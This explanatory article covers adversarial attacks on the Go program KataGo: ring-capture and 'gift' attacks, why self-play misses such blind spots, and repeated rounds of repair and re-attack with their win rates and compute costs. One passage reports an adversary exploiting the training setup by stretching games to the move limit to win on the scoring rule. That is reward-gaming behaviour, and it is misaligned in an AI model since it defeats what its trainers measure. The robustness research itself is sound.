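KataGo has since moved to transformers. On 29 July 2026, its developers released the first official version that supports them, describing the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. The first transformers joined the public training run on 25 August, which then began to use them for self-play. In an update on 15 September, the developers called the training "fast and healthy" but said that the networks were probably weaker than they should be because of training problems that they were trying to fix.

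These announcements give no results on ring positions, so they don't show whether the new networks evaluate rings better. Even an improvement would be hard to attribute to the transformer, because KataGo's training run now includes ring positions. To separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training data, someone would have to train a convolutional network and a transformer on the same games and then train a new adversary against each.

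## Why self-play leaves such gaps

Replacing the convolutional network with a transformer did not remove the ring error, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. This explanation is surprising at first, because self-play looks like a good way to find weaknesses. If one side can exploit a flaw, the other side loses, and the program learns from the loss. There is a proof that an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy nobody can exploit.

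### What the proof requires

The idealised form of self-play is fictitious play, for which Wang and colleagues cite a 1951 paper by Brown. In each round, both players choose the strategy that does best against the opponent's full record of past play. In a finite two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the players' average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Exploitability therefore falls towards zero.

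Rock-paper-scissors shows why the record matters. A program that only learns to beat its latest version goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and each version loses every game to the next. Suppose it instead answers the whole record. If the record contains r rocks, p papers and s scissors, the total score of each throw against it is

rock: s − p, paper: r − s, scissors: p − r

The program starts with one rock and switches throws whenever two are equally good. It then plays paper twice, scissors three times, rock three times, paper three times, and so on. The best throw against all the throws recorded so far always scores a total of exactly 1 point. After n rounds, a player who mixes the three throws in the recorded proportions therefore loses, on average, only 1/n of a point per game to the best opponent.

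Perfect play in Go needs no such mixing, because nothing is hidden, but imperfect programs can still cycle through the same weaknesses. A participant in the forum discussion with Wu imagines a network that can't recognise rings in general. It learns to avoid them in one corner, starts losing to rings in another, and forgets the first lesson while learning the second.

AlphaZero-style training differs from fictitious play in several ways:

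| Fictitious play | AlphaZero-style training |
|---|---|
| finds an exact best response in every round | improves the current policy a little, using a search that models the opponent as a copy of itself |
| responds to all earlier strategies | plays the current network and learns from a window of recent games |
| ends with the average of its strategies | ends with the latest network |
| can continue without limit and covers every position | stops after a finite number of games and learns from the positions in them |

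The lack of a best response matters most for rings. The ring adversary is a rough best response to one version of KataGo, and training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. Fictitious play would require finding an exact best response in every round.

### Nobody sets the trap

Self-play can correct the ring error only if a ring forms and the opponent surrounds and captures it. But both sides use the same network, which evaluates the ring as safe, so neither side plays to defend or attack it. The ring survives, and if its owner wins, the result enters the training data as evidence that the evaluation was right.

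AlphaZero does add some randomness. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, point out that it samples its moves at random only near the start of a game, so it explores later positions much less. At every turn it also adds noise to the policy for the current position:

P = (1 − ε) · p + ε · d

Here p is the policy's probability for a move, d is a random share of the noise, and ε is typically 0.25. The noise can draw the search to one neglected move, but a capture takes several. Suppose the attacker needs five moves that look pointless before the search can see the capture, and that the noise produces the right move one time in 100. The chance of getting all five is

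0.01⁵ = 1 in 10 billion

Even with 100 such opportunities in each of 100 million games, the training run would contain about one capture. These numbers are invented, and real captures are probably more common, since a move that helps surround a ring often has another purpose. But the chance of a capture shrinks with every additional move it requires, so a plan that a beginner can follow may be missing from millions of games.

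Wu's experience with KataGo supports this explanation. Once training included rings at the start of a few tenths of a percent of self-play games, the network's predictions in many of these positions changed dramatically within two months and were still improving. The network could learn about rings when it had examples, although some kinds were harder than others.

Large rings are rare in human games too, but the shortage tends to last in self-play because the program never plays an opponent with different blind spots. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing an opponent of identical strength and reasoning discourages exploration, so the program can settle on a rule for judging groups that works in its own games but fails on rings.

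### The claim that strong play is transitive

There was also a theoretical reason to expect few such weaknesses in strong programs. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) compares the strategies in a game to a spinning top, where height stands for strength and width for the amount of non-transitivity, or rock-paper-scissors patterns, at that strength. The top is wide in the middle and narrow at both ends, so these patterns should become rarer as players approach perfect play. A program that starts strong enough could then keep improving through simple self-play.

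"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that the wide part of the top exists in Go. Each player can first place stones on its own half of the board in an order that encodes an identity number. There are 180! possible orders, enough for about 1,000 bits. Each player then reads the other's number, and a shared table determines which of them resigns. With a suitable table, this gives a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Nobody would play like this to win, and the proof does not show that the upper end of the top is narrow.

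The evidence for the narrow end comes from experiments. For each of several games, Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 search programs of varying strength and played them against each other. They found the equilibrium mixture of all the programs, set aside the programs in that mixture as the first cluster, and repeated this with the rest. Larger clusters mean more non-transitivity, and the largest were in the middle. For Go, they used a 3×3 board. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports a similar shape in human chess games, and *JiangJun* (2023) reports one in human games of Chinese chess, where clusters shrink towards both high and low ratings.

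Unlike the search programs and the human players, the ring adversary was trained specifically to beat one opponent, KataGo. It fits badly into the strictest version of the theory, in which every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the novice, and the novice beat the adversary, so all three must be in the same layer. Everyone who beats the novice and loses to KataGo, including the professionals, must be in that layer too, so it would range from novices to the best program of 2022.

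Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that real games don't have such neat layers. Their looser version compares whole clusters of strategies, so one weak strategy may still beat a strong one. They also warn that training can produce highly exploitable programs, and they expect non-transitivity to cause more trouble for algorithms than for people. Perfect play is at the very tip of the spinning top, and KataGo may be further from it than its rating suggests. The adversary therefore doesn't refute the theory, but it shows that a program's high rating is poor evidence that weak opponents can't exploit it.

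### A test where perfect play is known

Nobody can compare KataGo's moves with perfect play on a full-size board, but this is possible in smaller games. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp and checked their moves with exact solvers.

In Chomp, two players take turns choosing a square on a grid, which removes that square and everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the poisoned square in the top left corner loses. The solver gives each position a Grundy number, which is the smallest whole number, starting from 0, that doesn't belong to any position reachable in one move. If the number is 0, the player to move loses against perfect play, so a winning move leaves the opponent in such a position.

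On a square board the first player can win by copying. Here is an example on a 4×4 board, where P is the poisoned square:

```
start      first player   opponent     first player
P o o o    P o o o        P o o o      P o . .
o o o o    o . . .        o . . .      o . . .
o o o o    o . . .        . . . .      . . . .
o o o o    o . . .        . . . .      . . . .
```

The first player leaves two arms of equal length. Whenever the opponent shortens one arm, the first player shortens the other to match, until only the poisoned square is left. On a board with unequal sides, the same opening leaves unequal arms, and the opponent can make them equal and win.

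The program played perfectly on 9×9 and 10×10, but the evidence is one self-play game on each board, and in both games the first player just copied the opponent. The rectangular boards have 60 self-play games each. On 9×10, two first moves win, and on 10×11 only one does. The program began with a losing move in all 120 games. Kong and colleagues then trained a second version that also received the solver's best moves as training targets:

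| Share of winning or best moves found | Chomp 9×10 | Chomp 10×11 | Connect Four |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ordinary training, own games | 60.9% | 47.4% | 78.5% |
| ordinary training, random positions | 50.0% | 40.0% | 58.9% |
| solver's moves added, own games | 94.8% | 100% | 84.9% |
| solver's moves added, random positions | 100% | 82.9% | 76.8% |

In Chomp, the same kind of network could find far more of the right moves with better training targets, so its size and design were not the main obstacle. Coverage also matters. On the 10×11 board, the second version made no mistakes in its own games but failed on about one in six random positions, many of which its own games may never reach.

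Kong and colleagues also measured something close to the problem with rings. They counted lost positions that the player to move went on to win because the opponent missed the win. With ordinary training, this happened in 117 of 814 lost Connect Four positions (14.4%) and in 3% to 4% of those in Chomp. In training, such a game would label a lost position as a win. But the solver's moves did not reliably reduce these cases, and in Connect Four the share rose to 17.4%, so wrong labels can't be the whole explanation.

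The same mechanism applies to Go, since KataGo also learns from the results of games in which both sides may miss the same capture. The percentages don't apply, because each Chomp program trained on only 7,000 games and might have done much better with more. People also find it hard to spot the winning moves on a rectangular Chomp board but easy to judge a threatened ring in Go. Kong and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their two games.

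### Starting from other positions

If the problem is that certain positions don't come up, one remedy is to start games from a wider range of positions. Trudeau and Bowling's Go-Exploit keeps an archive of positions that came up in earlier games or that the search looked at. Each self-play game starts from the empty board or a random position in the archive. The program then explores throughout the game, and the shorter games give it more independent results to learn from. Go-Exploit learned faster than AlphaZero in Connect Four and 9×9 Go.

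The archive can only contain positions that the program has already played or considered. Common positions also appear in it more often, so a shape that is rare in self-play will usually be rare in the archive. KataGo already used a similar method and still misjudged rings. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that KataGo starts some games after a few random moves or from slightly altered positions from earlier games.

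Tsai and colleagues choose starting positions by how wrong the program was. They define the regret of the position at move t as

R = 1/(T − t) · Σ (V − z)²

where V is the search's value for the chosen move at each turn from t to the end of the game at move T, and z is the result. An additional output of the network learns to pick out positions with high regret, including some that appeared only in the search. The program stores these positions and starts half its games from them until their regret falls.

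On 9×9, the method ended 76 Elo above AlphaZero and 96 above Go-Exploit. It also raised an already well-trained network's win rate against a KataGo network from 69.3% to 78.2%, while the other two methods made no clear difference. In one stored position, White could win only by forming a seki. Within a few rounds of training, the program's win rate from there rose from 47% to over 90%. In a second position with the same pattern, it rose from 47% to 85%. A repair for rings would need to teach the program this sort of general lesson.

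But regret compares the program's evaluations with the results of its own games. Suppose the search gives the owner of a doomed ring a value of 0.98 for the rest of the game. If the opponent never attacks and the owner wins, the regret is (0.98 − 1)² = 0.0004, and the method ignores the position. If the opponent happens to capture the ring and wins, and the value stays wrong for 90 of the last 100 moves, the regret is about 0.9 · (0.98 + 1)² ≈ 3.5, close to the maximum of 4. The method could therefore help the program learn a lot from a single accidental capture, but something else has to produce that capture.

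Neither study reports a test against a trained adversary. Their Go results also come from 9×9 boards, where the ring adversary did not set up rings.

A person can supply the missing positions instead, as Wu did with the whole-board problem *Igo Hatsuyōron 120*. According to Jane Street, KataGo received only the starting positions, not the moves or evaluations that people believed correct. Komi was set to KataGo's current estimate of a fair value, plus a little noise, so that small gains could decide the game. This method doesn't work for a weakness that nobody suspects.

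### Populations of opponents

A program can also train against opponents with different strategies. In policy-space response oracles (PSRO), it keeps a collection of policies and records their results against each other. It calculates an equilibrium mixture from these results, trains a new policy to beat the mixture, and adds that policy to the collection. This is closer to fictitious play, because old strategies stay in the collection and each new policy is an approximate best response.

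DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II, in a league of players. Some of these, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the others, and the main players then trained against the exploiters. An exploiter has much the same job as the ring adversary, and it doesn't have to evaluate the safety of groups the way the main player does. Of the methods here, this one most directly addresses the problem that no player in self-play sets the trap.

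The difficulty is the amount of computation required. Training ten exploiters, each with as much computation as the ring adversary, would take 1.4 times as much as KataGo's entire training. The ring adversary won most of its games after a third of its training, so shorter runs might be enough to expose a weakness, but nobody knows how many different weaknesses there are. In the theory of Czarnecki and colleagues, a population is guaranteed to improve steadily if it covers all the styles of play at its current level. If a novice and KataGo can belong to the same level, there could be an enormous number of styles to cover.

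Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both propose population methods for Go, but neither team tried PSRO or a league. There seems to be no published test of a population method against the ring attack. The closest experiment is iterated adversarial training, which alternates between training one adversary and one victim.

### DeepNash

DeepNash, also from DeepMind, learned Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces whose game tree is 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than that of Go. It learns through self-play without a population, but adds a penalty to the reward when a policy moves away from a reference policy. This slows the shift from one counter-strategy to the next. When the policy settles, it becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In theory, the latest policy then approaches an equilibrium, so there is no need to average over old ones.

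Tseng and colleagues suggest that DeepNash might discover strategies like the ring attack and train them away, but they did not test this, and nobody else seems to have published a test on Go exploits. The method is designed to stop cycling, which is only part of the problem. Its convergence proof, like that of fictitious play, doesn't cover a large neural network that learns from a limited number of games. Stratego also rewards unpredictable play, which makes the games more varied, but Go doesn't give programs this incentive to vary their moves. If both sides still evaluate a ring as safe and leave it alone, a penalty for changing the policy doesn't encourage either side to attack it.

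## Repairing the failure and testing the repair

After Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing early, the pass-adversary lost every game, but the next adversary they trained won by capturing rings of stones. Beating an old adversary doesn't show that a program can beat a new one. To test a repair properly, researchers have to freeze the repaired program, train a new adversary against it, and report how often that adversary wins and how much compute its training took.

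Researchers usually create the new adversary by fine-tuning an existing one, that is, continuing to train it against the repaired program, instead of starting from random parameters. A real attacker would have no reason to discard a working attack either.

### Three standards of robustness

Tseng and colleagues, who ran most of the tests of repaired programs, judge the programs by three standards. One of these, human robustness, rules out mistakes that a person would not make. It is defined using a hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game and can hand individual decisions to a person of ordinary skill, without hints or hindsight. A program fails this standard if that person would consistently and intentionally get a much better result than the program.

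The observer is necessary because KataGo plays better than people in almost every position, so nobody could tell in advance when a person should take over. In a ring game, the observer would call in an amateur when KataGo has its last chance to save the ring, and the amateur would capture the group inside it. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky rescues, such as a beginner's needless capture that happens to break up a ring attack.

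Training-compute robustness measures how expensive a successful attack is. For a program that uses a fixed amount of search per move,

R(p) = the least computation that trains an adversary to win at least a share 1 − p of its games

where the adversary may use no more computation per move than the program does. Nobody can calculate R(p), because a cheaper way to train an adversary may always exist, but each successful adversary gives an upper limit. If one wins 75% of its games after 3,671 GPU-days of training, then R(0.25) is at most 3,671 GPU-days. A copy of the program would win half its games, so R(0.5) can't exceed the cost of training the program itself. Tseng and colleagues therefore also state the cost of an attack as a share of the victim's training cost.

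Inference-compute robustness describes how quickly a program's results improve when it searches more. As a baseline, Tseng and colleagues play the program against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. Every repaired program needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat its own copy, so none did well by this standard.

### Training from ring positions

KataGo's public training run began positional adversarial training in December 2022, starting about 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. Wu chose these positions by hand from the adversary's games and spent several hours adding versions in which the same ring had different numbers of liberties, or different numbers of eyes that look false but are real. KataGo played both sides from each position and learned from the results, without being given the right moves.

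In the forum thread that RobertJasiek started, Wu wrote that most of the early improvement was in positions only a few moves before the capture, and that the learning still had to "propagate backward". This follows from how KataGo trains. Once the network correctly evaluates positions two moves before the capture, a search that starts four moves before it can reach a correct value. The next network learns from that search, and searches from still earlier positions can then rely on that network. Meanwhile, an attacker can win by making the capture inevitable further in advance, and Wu thought the network of the time was probably still quite exploitable in this way.

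By May 2023 the original adversary rarely beat KataGo. Against the last network before the change, it had won all 50 games at 200 visits per move. Against the May 2023 network, it won 118 of 2,000 games (5.9%) when KataGo played without search, and none of 400 when KataGo used 1,600 visits.

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page of games on the project's website, the adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) against the same network at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits it won 7 of 40 (17.5%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 33%). It still captured rings, but now built them in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

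Fine-tuning also lowered the adversary's win rate against the unrepaired 2022 network, from 97% to 56% at 4,096 visits. The repair had therefore blocked some ring attacks, and the adversary had specialised in others that still worked.

### A year of ring positions

Online players kept finding new kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged, and Wu added these to the training positions. By December 2023, KataGo had trained on rings for a year. Tseng and colleagues estimate that that month's strongest network was superhuman with only 64 visits per move.

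Fine-tuning the adversary against KataGo's new networks as they came out, from August to December 2023, took 1,098 GPU-days. The resulting adversary won 65% of its games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

The group inside the ring had almost the same shape in every game. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the training left fewer ways to attack KataGo, so the adversary had to use a narrower plan. In one game described in *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, the adversary completed the inner shape at move 122. KataGo, searching 65,536 visits, had its last chance to save the ring at move 210 and lost the ring at move 217.

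### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also looked for attacks that did not use rings. They took an early version of the original adversary, from before it had learned to use rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network for about 1,700 GPU-days. This gift-adversary won 91% of its games at 512 visits per move. Its training, including that of the early version, took about 6% as much computation as KataGo's.

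The attack is named after KataGo's mistake of giving away two stones for nothing. In this invented position, White (O) is KataGo and Black (X) is the adversary. The diagrams show the lower part of a small board whose rightmost column is f. White's outer stones are safe.

```
    start          White d1       Black b1       Black c1
3  O O O O O O    O O O O O O    O O O O O O    O O O O O O
2  O O X X X X    O O X X X X    O O X X X X    O O X X X X
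1  O . O . X .    O . O O X .    O X . . X .    O X X . X .
   a b c d e f    a b c d e f    a b c d e f    a b c d e f
```

Black's group is dead at the start. It has one eye, at f1, and if Black plays d1, White captures everything by playing f1. White can leave the position alone, or connect at b1 to remove any doubt.

White plays d1 instead. The white stones on c1 and d1 now have only one liberty, so Black plays b1 and captures both. The black stone on b1 is now in atari, but the ko rule forbids White from capturing it at c1 because that would recreate the position in the first diagram. White has to play elsewhere, and Black then plays c1. Black's group now has eyes at d1 and f1 and can never be captured.

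Go players call this pattern sending two, returning one. Even if White could retake at c1, White would gain nothing, because the board would return to its earlier position. White could retake legally after making a threat elsewhere that Black had to answer, because the two extra stones would make the position new. An attacker therefore tries to leave KataGo without such threats.

In a game described in *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, and it repeated the offer several times there and on the left side without harm. At move 263 the adversary made an eye for a dead group at the top, so another offer would bring that group to life. KataGo made that offer at move 344. The adversary captured the two stones, KataGo could not retake, and the group had its second eye at move 347. KataGo still seemed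 to be ahead, but the same thing happened on the left from move 366, and the adversary won by 10.5 points.

The adversary also learned to exploit a weakness in the training setup by using ko fights to prolong games to the 900-move limit, when the program scored the board as it stood. This could have rewarded positions that the adversary would have lost if play had continued. Tseng and colleagues began to count such games as losses, which reduced their share from 59% to 22%. They then penalized these games more heavily than any ordinary loss, which eliminated them.

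### Why KataGo overlooks the ko rule

The gift is odd because KataGo trained under rules of this kind, and one of its inputs marks moves the ko rule forbids. But that input covers only the current position. When White considers d1 in the example, the forbidden move at c1 is still two moves away, so the network has to predict the ban.

Wu examined the network's outputs and found that it doesn't do this. The example uses the positional superko rule. A variant, situational superko, forbids repeating a position only if the same player is to move. White was to move at the start of the example, but Black would be to move after White retakes at c1. The variant therefore allows White to retake, and the gift does no harm. The network's predictions should differ between the two rules, but they stayed the same in the gift positions that Wu checked.

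The choice of rule makes no difference more than 99.9% of the time, and Wu's best guess is that the network has overgeneralised from those positions. Similar shapes are fairly common in normal games, but the stones are usually played in another order. If White already has a stone on d1 and then adds the one on c1, White can retake at c1 after Black captures both, because the board has never had a white stone on c1 with d1 empty. The network was trained on many such harmless cases and very few in which the order of moves reverses the result.

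Because the damage comes only two or three moves after the gift, the adversary's win rate drops sharply once KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits. The adversary also won no games against the 2022 network or the transformer, even at 4 visits. But Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged positions from the attack. As with Leela Zero and rings, the adversary probably failed because it couldn't steer an unfamiliar opponent into such a position.

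### The same repair again

In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift attack and the newest ring attack to KataGo's training. By May the gift adversary's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to zero, with no wins in 200 games, and the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. This repair worked faster than the first.

Tseng and colleagues then took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and fine-tuned it against the May 2024 network. After only 293 GPU-days, it won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training. It builds larger, longer rings than the earlier adversaries.

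| KataGo network | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search | New training, GPU-days | Whole attack, share of KataGo's cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022, no ring positions | 97% | 72% at 10 million | 2,223 | 10% |
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 | 1,155 | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 | 1,098 | 13% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 | 293 | 9% |

The last column includes the compute used to train the earlier adversaries from which each attack started. The original attack is listed at 10%, rather than the 14% Wang and colleagues estimated, because Tseng and colleagues account for the extra search in KataGo's later self-play and so estimate that KataGo took more compute to train.

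We can't safely conclude from the table that KataGo became easier to attack after 2023, because the adversary trained against the December 2023 network had probably just learned a worse strategy than the later one. Against that network at 65,536 visits, it won 27% of games, while the adversary trained against the May 2024 network won 35%. Tseng and colleagues attribute the earlier adversary's weakness to its long curriculum and a narrow kind of ring that was hard to improve on.

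The results show that KataGo was not safe even after more than a year of training on rings. Ignoring sampling error, the 75% win rate at 4,096 visits means an exploitability of at least 0.5, and the lower bound is still 0.12 at 65,536 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method requires someone to choose the positions, and it uses few of them, because KataGo's main purpose is to play and analyse normal games. Tseng and colleagues tried a more automatic and more intensive method, iterated adversarial training. They started with the KataGo network of 2022 and the original ring adversary, and repeated two steps:

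1. Train KataGo against a frozen copy of the latest adversary until its win rate stops improving.
2. Freeze KataGo and fine-tune the adversary against it.

During the first step, 18% of KataGo's games were against the adversary and 82% were ordinary self-play, which preserved its general strength. KataGo learns from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own in games against the adversary. Self-play therefore supplied

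2 · 0.82 / (2 · 0.82 + 0.18) ≈ 90%

of the moves it learned from. In preliminary tests, a share of 80% or less often made KataGo much weaker, while 95% or more slowed its progress against the adversary.

Tseng and colleagues completed nine rounds:

| Round | Training KataGo, GPU-days | Training the adversary, GPU-days | Most search by KataGo in the adversary's training |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 visits |
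| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

In every round, KataGo at 256 visits soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary. But it rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary was otherwise a very weak player, and it still lost many games with only a few visits.

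With at least 16 visits, KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries as well as the latest one, so forgetting was not the problem. It probably retained this ability because games from every earlier round stayed in its training data. The adversaries could also still beat the earlier versions of KataGo, so the two sides did not cycle through the same strategies, as a program learning rock-paper-scissors might.

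Each new adversary found another version of the ring attack. The first built a small living group inside a ring that had an eye, and the second built a very large inner group. Later ones used small inner groups near the edge of their own territory, then groups that depended on ko fights. The last one settled on a small diamond of stones, which KataGo surrounded with a square. A person would see these as minor variations, and someone who can stop one can almost certainly stop them all, but KataGo had to learn each one largely from scratch.

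The ninth adversary won 59% of its games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had never trained against more than 512 visits. Its whole training history took 26% as much computation as the final KataGo's, counting the earlier adversaries as part of KataGo's training.

The repair also made KataGo slightly weaker in normal play, by about 107 Elo points at 4,096 visits. At that setting, the unrepaired 2022 network beat the final version in 66% of games, while the adversary beat it in 59%. The evidence for a blind spot is therefore the adversary's way of winning, by capturing rings that an amateur would have saved, rather than its win rate.

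### Attackers who missed the earlier rounds

The ninth adversary had followed every round of the repair, an advantage that an outsider might not have. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries against only the final KataGo.

Like the gift attack, one attacker started from the early adversary that had not yet learned to use rings, but it soon learned a ring attack anyway. After 1,401 GPU-days, 5% of the compute used to train the final KataGo, it won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

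This adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari and gets KataGo to build rings that contain bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with two empty points between them. The connection is normally secure because if the opponent plays on one of the points, the owner can play on the other. The adversary finally plays on one of these points, and KataGo makes the usual connecting move, although it could capture one of the many stones in atari instead. The connecting move fills the ring's last safe liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next turn.

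The other adversary, fine-tuned from the original ring adversary, begins by passing several times. It won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. When it plays Black and passes first, KataGo could pass too and win through komi, but a KataGo setting used in these tests prevented that. Without that setting, the attack no longer works when the adversary plays Black. Tseng and colleagues expect that training without the setting would have produced a different ring attack.

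Both adversaries used 600 visits per move against KataGo's 512, so they might have won by searching more. To check this, Tseng and colleagues reduced the search of these two and of the gift-adversary. With 64 visits, the three still won 55% to 91% of their games, and with no search they won 13% to 29%. They were therefore winning mostly by exploiting KataGo's errors rather than by searching more.

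The two late adversaries' poor results at 4,096 visits are the best sign that the nine rounds achieved something. The original adversary won 94% of its games against the unrepaired KataGo at that level after 1,206 GPU-days of training, also counted from a random start. But the ninth adversary shows that the final KataGo still has serious weaknesses at much higher levels of search, and that the two late adversaries failed to find them.

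It is hard to know how much more training they would have needed. Their progress had stalled, but the original adversary also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found an attack that worked against deep search. The starting point also seems to matter, because an adversary that starts with a shallow trap may keep refining it and never find a deeper one.

The two kinds of repair also left some of the same weaknesses. The ninth adversary, trained only in the iterated experiment, won 36% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. The adversary trained against the December network won only 5% of its games against the final version from the iterated experiment.

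### Which attacks a person can repeat

Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten the unrepaired KataGo without a computer's help, studied the new attacks and tried them too. These games were against the December 2023 network:

| Attack | Most search at which Pelrine won | Difficulty |
|---|---:|---|
| gift | none | several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed |
| ring adversary trained on the December 2023 network | 512 visits | more than 20 attempts |
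| larger ring | 4,096 visits | won on the third attempt |

Pelrine could easily set up the shapes for the gift attack, but he had difficulty getting KataGo to make the gift when it searched. KataGo plays valuable moves elsewhere if there are any, and otherwise searches the area around the gift more thoroughly and detects the danger. Tseng and colleagues think the adversary can, up to a point, balance these moves more precisely than a person can.

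The narrow ring attack was the hardest to repeat. In the game where it finally worked, Pelrine made a threat at move 277 to cut off and capture the tail of KataGo's ring. The same move took away one of the ring's liberties. KataGo let Pelrine capture the tail, which was reasonable because connecting would have lost the whole ring. It could still have saved the rest by capturing part of the group inside, but it played elsewhere at move 280. Pelrine then filled another liberty, and the ring could no longer escape. The threat to the tail may have helped hide the danger to the rest of the ring.

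The larger ring needed less preparation. Pelrine gave the surrounding groups many liberties, so KataGo would have to detect the danger early. KataGo missed its last chance at move 232, when it could have forced a seki and gained time to capture another of the groups around its ring. Pelrine captured the ring at move 253.

All the repairs clearly failed by the standard of human robustness. Even an amateur who couldn't carry out these attacks could stop them by capturing the group inside the ring, connecting instead of offering the gift, or not filling the ring's last liberty.

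### Whether defence can catch up

Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage. Each new adversary they trained against a repaired KataGo learned to win, usually with a small fraction of the compute used to train the victim. Wang and colleagues were more hopeful after the first repair. Their adversary improved much more slowly against the May 2023 network than it had against the unrepaired one, and they roughly estimated that it would need 10,000 GPU-days to win 90% of games at 4,096 visits. They thought that with much more training on rings, attacks might require too much compute to be practical.

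The later results don't settle this. The attack on the May 2024 network needed only 293 additional GPU-days, but it reused an adversary that had already taken 3,378 GPU-days to train. Over the nine rounds, the computation needed for an attack rose and fell without a clear trend. Any trend would be hard to see because Tseng and colleagues stopped some of the attacks early to save computation, when KataGo was still searching only 16 or 32 visits.

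Repairing a known weakness takes much less compute than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. A defender who receives an attack from someone else can therefore repair the weakness with relatively little compute. But a defender who wants to be ready for unknown attacks has to find them first, which takes about as much compute as it takes an attacker. The defender also has to find nearly all of them, while an attacker needs only one.

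Much then depends on how many different attacks there are, and how much KataGo learns from each one. Wu thinks the number of possible ring positions is enormous. The ring can be large or small, with a big eye, a small eye or none. The inner group can be alive, dead or unsettled, and may be racing against the ring for liberties. There may be kos, and even a ring inside the ring. Ten such features with three possibilities each would give

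3¹⁰ = 59,049

kinds of position. An average round of attack and defence took about 600 GPU-days, so a separate round for each kind would take about 35 million GPU-days, more than 1,600 times the cost of training the 2022 network. If each round also taught KataGo to handle a thousand related kinds, 60 rounds would be enough, at less than twice that network's training cost. The ten features are an invented example, but they show why generalisation matters more than the exact price of a round.

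The nine rounds suggest that KataGo generalises too little, since each small variation in the inner group gave the adversary another way to win. KataGo may still have learned something general, because the final version was much harder to beat at 4,096 visits for an adversary that started without a ring attack, even though KataGo had not seen that adversary's bamboo-joint rings before.

Tseng and colleagues still think that training a Go program on a large enough collection of attacks may protect it completely. The main obstacle is the time needed to find the attacks. One possible shortcut is latent adversarial training, which disturbs the numbers inside the network directly instead of searching for a real game that would mislead it. Another is to let the program keep learning while an adversary trains against it, so that the adversary no longer faces a fixed program. They tested neither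 on Go.

### KataGo in 2026

In the interview Go Magic published, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges "the vast majority" of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But Wu considers the underlying problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a network reliable in such positions. Wu expects that KataGo will still fail on some large rings, because liberties, eyes and kos can combine in so many ways.

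The improvement is useful for people who review games with KataGo. The large rings that arise by chance are probably more like KataGo's training examples than like positions an adversary has chosen. But Wu gives no error rate, and the positions KataGo used to get wrong are mostly ones people had already found. KataGo had learned to handle the known attacks by May 2024, just before a new adversary won 75% of its games.

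That adversary still seems to be the latest publicly described one trained against KataGo's main networks. KataGo began releasing larger convolutional networks in the same month and added transformers in August 2026. Shin's match in July 2026 tested KataGo only in ordinary handicap play. A new test would have to fine-tune an adversary on one of the current networks, measure its win rate at several levels of search, and compare the compute it needed with the 293 GPU-days that were enough in 2024.
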